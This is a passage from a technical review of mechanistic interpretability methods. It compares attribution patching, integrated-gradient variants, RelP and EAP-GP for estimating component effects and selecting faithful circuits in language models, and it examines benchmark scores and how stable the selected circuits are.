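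In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang scored the 14,336 neurons in individual layers of Gemma-2-9B on the IOI task. Eight-point single-component IG on just 256 neurons took 147 seconds per layer, while measuring all 14,336 exactly took 125 seconds. Four-point IG gave the same overall error as eight-point IG, which suggests that integration was already accurate for the selected neurons and that the remaining error came from the neurons left uncorrected.

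The second-order correction would have a clear advantage if a single calculation could serve every component. Zhang and Wang describe a calculation in an appendix that computes Hδ for all the components together and then takes each component's part of the result. However, component i's part is the sum of H_ij δ_j over every component j, so it includes interactions with all the other components, which an isolated interchange effect excludes.

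For components in the same layer, the quadratic formulas in the previous section show that the shared calculation subtracts ½(H_ii d_i² + C_i) from attribution patching's clean-run estimate, which gives the joint-path IG score rather than the removal effect. A separate calculation for component i would subtract only ½ H_ii d_i² and give the removal effect exactly.

These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature between each head and the others on the IOI task in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of these interaction terms (the square root of the sum of their squares) had a median of 77 times the head's own curvature. The shared calculation saves a lot of compute, but it may not estimate the same effect as a separate one.

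### Errors that remain with more steps

Single-component IG should converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows. Zhang and Wang state this and treat the accuracy of per-head IG as the best achievable. Yet on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, ten steps reduced the top-5 error only from 51.71% to 40.57%. The five-part correction, which should converge to the same value, gave an error of 40.66%. In all five models they tested on factual recall, the lowest error with either method was above 30%.

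Zhang and Wang report a calculation with more steps in only one case, and the extra steps did not reduce the error. On Pythia-410M's IOI task, the error was 17.26% with ten IG steps and 18.47% with 35. If it had come mainly from quadrature and fallen as 1/n, it would have been about 5% with 35 steps. Zhang and Wang do not explain the remaining error in the main text or appendices.

On Gemma-2-2B's factual recall, the two methods' errors differ by only 0.09 percentage points, even though one method averages ten gradients and the other uses gradients and curvature at five points. If both were sampling the path too coarsely, we would expect their errors to differ more. Both may therefore have converged to a value other than the measured effect.

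The integrated gradients (IG) path and the measurement may have used different interventions. The paper's introduction describes restoration, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Its appendix describes an IG path that gives the removal effect, with one head moving from its clean to its corrupted value while every other head stays clean. If the code followed both descriptions, IG would converge to the wrong effect for any head whose removal and restoration effects differ. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the error of about 3% on GPT-2's IOI task makes a mismatch less likely there.

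Small denominators are another possible explanation. Top-5 error is divided by the range of measured effects, and a random token may hardly change the output on some prompts, which would make that range small. If Zhang and Wang calculated the error separately for each prompt, small rounding errors could become large percentages on those prompts and dominate the average. Some of their other results fit this explanation. When they took replacement activations from other prompts in the same factual task, the one-part correction reduced the median relative error from 17.0% to 3.5%. But this median covers all heads, so it could hide large errors in the five most important ones.

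A researcher could narrow down the cause of the 40% error by comparing a head's IG score with the change in the metric between the two ends of the head's integration path. If these match but the separately measured effect differs, the path and the measurement used different interventions. If they don't match, the integration or the arithmetic is wrong. Without this check, the error should not count as evidence that single-component IG is inherently inaccurate on factual recall.

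### Calibration with a few measurements

Zhang and colleagues use a small number of measured effects to correct first-order estimates. They allow 256 measurements for each prompt and layer. They rank the neurons by the size of their attribution-patching scores, divide the ranking into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each group. They measure the effects of these 64 neurons and add the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores.

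In Gemma-2-9B, calibration lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on indirect object identification (IOI), 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with spending the same computing time entirely on the neurons with the largest scores. Calibration works because the errors for many neurons on one prompt have the same sign, so a single shift reduces most of them.

The sample needs to be random because neurons with large estimated effects have errors that are not typical of the others. Calculating the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest scores instead, and applying it to the rest, increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Gemma's IOI task.

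The uncorrected estimates were accurate by this study's main percentage measure, the total absolute error divided by the total size of the measured effects. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching had an error of 1.8%. Zhang and Wang report a top-5 error of 60.82% for the same model and type of task. These figures are compatible because the 1.8% covers every neuron in a layer, while the 60.82% covers only the five most important attention heads and uses different counterfactual prompts and a different denominator. A claim that attribution patching "works" in a model therefore needs to specify the components and the measure.

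Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors repeat from one prompt to the next. They split their calibration prompts into two halves and compared each attention head's errors between the halves, finding correlations between 0.57 and 0.81 for heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the error has the same sign on every prompt, so averaging attribution-patching scores over a dataset does not remove it.

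Because a head's error repeats across prompts, its average score can be corrected without measuring it on new prompts. Using 1,600 measurements from 50 prompts, the researchers calculated an average error for each measured head and added it to the head's average score on 100 other prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. They estimate that an analysis needs at least roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before this calibration gives better results than spending the same compute on direct measurements.

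On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they chose what to measure. On each calibration prompt, they measured the heads with the largest attribution-patching scores first, so they measured many heads only on prompts where their scores were unusually large. The average error on those prompts can differ from the average over all prompts, even in sign. Choosing the calibration prompts for each head at random would avoid this bias, but more of the measurements would go to heads with little effect.

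## Circuits selected by path-based scores

Many researchers use these scores only to choose a circuit, not to estimate effect sizes. A circuit is a small set of components or connections that should reproduce the network's behaviour without the rest of the network. An error in a score then matters only if it moves a component or connection across the cut-off.

### From scores to a circuit

Hanna and colleagues treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that contain its neurons). An edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and measuring the causal effect of all of them takes one forward pass per edge for each pair of prompts.

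The simplest way to build a circuit of n edges is to take the n edges with the largest absolute scores. The sign doesn't matter, because an edge that lowers the metric is also part of how the network works. But this rule can select edges that have no path to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore use a greedy search that starts at the output logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that feeds a node already in the circuit. They then delete any node left without incoming or outgoing edges.

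To test the circuit, they run the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its stored activation from the counterfactual run. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source computes in the current run. The result is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′)).

A value of 1 means the circuit gives the same metric as the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the counterfactual run. On the agreement task, pythia-1b's metric is +3.48 for the full network and −3.48 for the counterfactual run, so a circuit would need a metric of 2.44 to reach 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

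This test gives little evidence about whether the scores are accurate. Suppose the metric is the sum of contributions from six components, and the circuit keeps three of those components.

| Component | True contribution | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total absolute error | | 45.4 | 4.6 |
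| Faithfulness of the top three | | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Method 1 gets every score wrong and reverses the order of A, B and C, but it selects the best possible circuit. Method 2 has about a tenth of Method 1's total error and gets five scores exactly right. However, it underestimates A, perhaps because of saturation, so its circuit omits A and loses half of the behaviour. Selecting D instead of C would do little harm, since a circuit of A, B and D has a faithfulness of 0.85. A selection method therefore needs to keep large components above the cut-off, but the rest of its ranking matters little.

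When components interact, inaccurate estimates of removal effects can select a better circuit than the exact effects. In the OR gate, each component has a removal effect of 0, so a researcher who ranks by removal effect might drop both and lose the behaviour. IG gives each component a score of 1/2, and keeping either one gives a faithfulness of 1. The two single-component circuits are equally faithful but share no components.

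### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to edges, with the gradient taken at the edge's destination. Syed, Rager and Conmy found that circuits chosen this way overlapped well with circuits researchers had worked out by hand. But Hanna and colleagues later found that overlap was a poor guide to faithfulness. On the IOI task, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0. On the greater-than task, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

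Their alternative, EAP-IG, scores edges with IG-inputs, despite that method's error for components that move unevenly.

Averaging gradients along the path also makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence usable as a metric. EAP takes its only gradient at the clean input, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is therefore zero. The gradients on blended prompts generally are not zero. Suppose the divergence is t², where t is the distance from the clean input and the counterfactual is at t = 1. EAP-IG with five points uses t = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The average gradient over them is 0.8, while the true change is 1. The gradient at t = 0 is zero, so including that point lowers the average, but in this quadratic case it lowers all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

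Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact removal effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small:

- On IOI, circuits from exact effects quickly passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference. With the KL divergence, EAP-IG did not have this problem.
- On a task about gendered pronouns, both gradient methods trailed the exact effects slightly, and only in circuits of up to 500 edges.
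- On greater-than, EAP-IG was about 0.1 more faithful than EAP at small sizes. On a task that asks for the country a capital belongs to, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, deleting disconnected nodes left nothing at all.
- On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with the KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges. EAP was about halfway there, and exact effects did not reach full faithfulness either.

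Much of EAP's failure on agreement came from scoring one necessary edge too low, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about EAP-IG's success on word categories, because it may have left out heads that work against the right answer. Omitting those heads would raise the metric without explaining the network better.

Hanna and colleagues found little evidence that EAP-IG outperforms EAP because its scores are closer to the measured effects. Its estimation error was not consistently lower than EAP's, and the difference between the methods was small compared with the errors. EAP's ranking of all edges agreed better with the exact ranking by Kendall's tau, but EAP-IG had the higher Pearson correlation on every task, always above 0.8. EAP-IG's top-ranked edges also overlapped more with the exact ones in lists shorter than about 50, which matters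 because those edges decide whether a small circuit works.

The integral may also matter less than the name suggests. Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps in EAP-IG on three tasks and found that three steps were enough, but chose five to be safe. They also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the counterfactual. EAP-IG with five steps beat this average only on agreement. With two steps, EAP-IG did worse than the average, although both used two gradients.

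The placement of the points can explain that. If the gradient changes at a constant rate, averaging the gradients at the two ends gives the exact integral. Two-step EAP-IG instead uses the halfway point and the clean end, so its average equals the gradient three-quarters of the way to the clean prompt. EAP-IG may improve on EAP mainly because it takes some gradients closer to the counterfactual prompt, where a component saturated on the clean prompt may still respond.

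### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparisons like these depend on the chosen tasks and circuit sizes. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardises both. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and tests each model only on tasks it can do reasonably well. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a harder set. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual.

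For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio, which is higher when the method finds components that help the model. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lowest when the circuit behaves like the full model at every size, including where the model performs badly. The table gives the CMD for circuits chosen with counterfactual activations. Both versions of EAP-IG used five steps.

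| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
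| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so all three methods did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input-based version performs best on average on both measures. But its lead over plain EAP is small and comes entirely from IOI in Qwen-2.5. Without that row, EAP's mean is 0.068 and the input-based version's is 0.073. The activation-based version has the lowest mean if we leave out the two ARC tests on Llama-3.1, where it does much worse than the others.

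IG helped more consistently when Mueller and colleagues scored whole nodes instead of edges, lowering the CMD in ten of the eleven tests. Node circuits still did worse than edge circuits overall, because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

The CMD also gives small circuits little weight. It measures area along an axis that runs from none of the edges to all of them, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for 80% of that axis. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges, and everything from 5% on, would score about 0.03. That score would match the better entries in the table, even though the method would fail at the circuit sizes Hanna and colleagues wanted.

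Exact edge effects had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, they scored 0.49, while the activation-based version scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because exact measurement is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. The OR gate is an extreme case of the second problem.

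They also trained a model to implement a known circuit for IOI so that they could check the selected edges against it. The AUROC was 0.81 for the activation-based version, 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for the input-based version. The input-based version had the best average CMD but was the worst of the three at identifying the circuit's edges, though this was a single model.

### RelP and a path that avoids flat regions

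Two later methods change how the gradient is computed or where it is taken. RelP (relevance patching) takes one backward pass through a modified network. As Arora and colleagues describe it for Llama 3, the pass treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants. For the activation function SiLU, which computes x × σ(x), it holds σ(x) at its value in the clean run. Where the network multiplies two signals, the pass halves the gradient to each, so each gets half of the credit for the product.

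With a zero baseline, these rules conserve the total score from layer to layer. They can also correct errors that attribution patching makes. But when the baseline is a counterfactual activation, holding σ(x) fixed can introduce an error. The table shows both cases for a single SiLU whose input is −4 in the clean run.

| Baseline input | Actual change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
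| 0 | −0.072 | +0.211 | −0.072 |
| −1 | +0.197 | +0.158 | −0.054 |

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ten-step IG-activations on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored components on 300 prompt pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 others. RelP did better in almost all settings with a tenth of the backward passes. The exception was sparse-autoencoder features in the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement. When the components were individual neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and replacing them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

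They then scored the edges among the top 1,000 neurons. RelP did better than IG-inputs and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges when it blocked indirect routes through other MLP blocks. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

These results show that RelP ranks components well for this purpose. But a comparison at ten steps can't distinguish quadrature error from a problem with the path, so the results don't show that integrated gradients fails in principle. Evidence on how well RelP estimates individual effects is mixed. In tests on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, *RelP* (2025), which introduced the method, found that it approximated measured effects more accurately than attribution patching, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Im and colleagues' study of edits, the correlation between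 RelP's estimates and measured effects was below 0.2.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, kept the averaging but changed the path. For an edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path, and argued that points in these saturated regions make the scores unreliable. Their path starts at the clean activation and at each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the counterfactual activation. They tested GPT-2 small, medium and XL on six datasets, and report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful on a single dataset than those of the same size from earlier gradient methods.

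The explanation for the gain is less convincing than the measurement. The metric does not change along a flat stretch of the path, so the exact integral correctly counts that stretch as zero. Flat stretches cause errors only when a few points have to represent the whole path. The published formula also multiplies the whole activation difference by a plain average of the gradients, as IG-inputs does, so the scores are not guaranteed to sum to a particular total.

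Each EAP-GP step also has a length of exactly one, whatever the distance to the counterfactual. In the sigmoid example, the activation goes from 10 to 0, so five steps reach only 5. The formula then gives a score of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for five-step EAP-IG and a true effect of 0.5. EAP-GP may still choose good circuits, since choosing a circuit requires only a useful ranking of edges.

### Whether the same circuit comes back

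There may be many faithful circuits for the same behavior. If a researcher repeats the search and finds a different one, the cause may be a difference in the prompts, the scoring method, the replacement values or the cut-off, and only some of these are evidence about the quality of the scores.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt. An edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, and because the measurements were exact, approximation error can't explain the variation. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 0.50 and 0.45, and each effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, independently of the other. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge has the higher average in about 36%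 of samples. With 10,000 prompts, this happens about once in 5,000 samples. If the cut-off falls between the two edges, using only 100 prompts will often lead to selecting the wrong one, even though every measurement is exact.

Méloux and colleagues then reran the whole search on 100 resampled datasets, and also tried new prompts, paraphrases and random noise in place of a fixed counterfactual. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They report that EAP and EAP-IG add estimation noise to the variation already present between prompts, and that the selected circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change. When they varied several choices at once on the greater-than task, no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others.

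Other work finds much more stability. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes the circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP as highly stable when the data are resampled. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search on three sets of prompts in each of four models. The circuits had a Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one circuit, between 0.8 and 1.0. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. Three searches are few, but such a high overlap is evidence against the idea that instability is unavoidable. The difference could come from the number of prompts, the size of the circuit and how closely the scores cluster around the cut-off, so stability needs to be checked for each task.

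The scoring method strongly affects which circuit is selected, even when the data is fixed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. The two methods' component scores had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the two Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

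The choice of replacement values also affects how well EAP performs. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, its mean CMD was 0.19 when the scores used mean activations and 0.075 when they used counterfactual ones. The test also used counterfactual values, so the scores did better when they matched the test, as in Dhawan's fly network. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that the counterfactual prompt shapes the circuit. They instead look for directions that the gradients of the model's weights share across paraphrases. On twelve tasks in two small models, this matched or beat the EAP family. Their test still replaces activations with counterfactual ones, so the choice of prompt affects the evaluation, though not the scores.

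The cut-off for including components in a circuit can change the result even when the scores stay the same. Li and Subramani chose the top 10% of components on each example, then kept those that appeared in at least a given share of examples. They measured what fraction of each example's circuit belonged to this common set. With the same EAP-IG scores, the median was 88.6% when a component had to appear in at least half of the examples. The mean was 60.8% when it had to appear in at least 85% of them, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. Reporting how often each component was selected, alongside its score, would let readers see which components are close to the cut-off.

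For individual neurons the corresponding median was 3.9%, so examples of the same task mostly selected different neurons. But the neurons that recurred were more specific to their task. Setting a task's own neuron circuit to zero lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they used mean values instead of zero.

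EAP-IG may have scored these components correctly despite their low specificity. If every task needs an MLP block, the block's measured effect will be large on every task, and an exact method would also select it. Of the 17 components in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks. Components can also recur without being important. On a Boolean logic task, much the same components appeared from example to example, but zeroing them did little more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and type.
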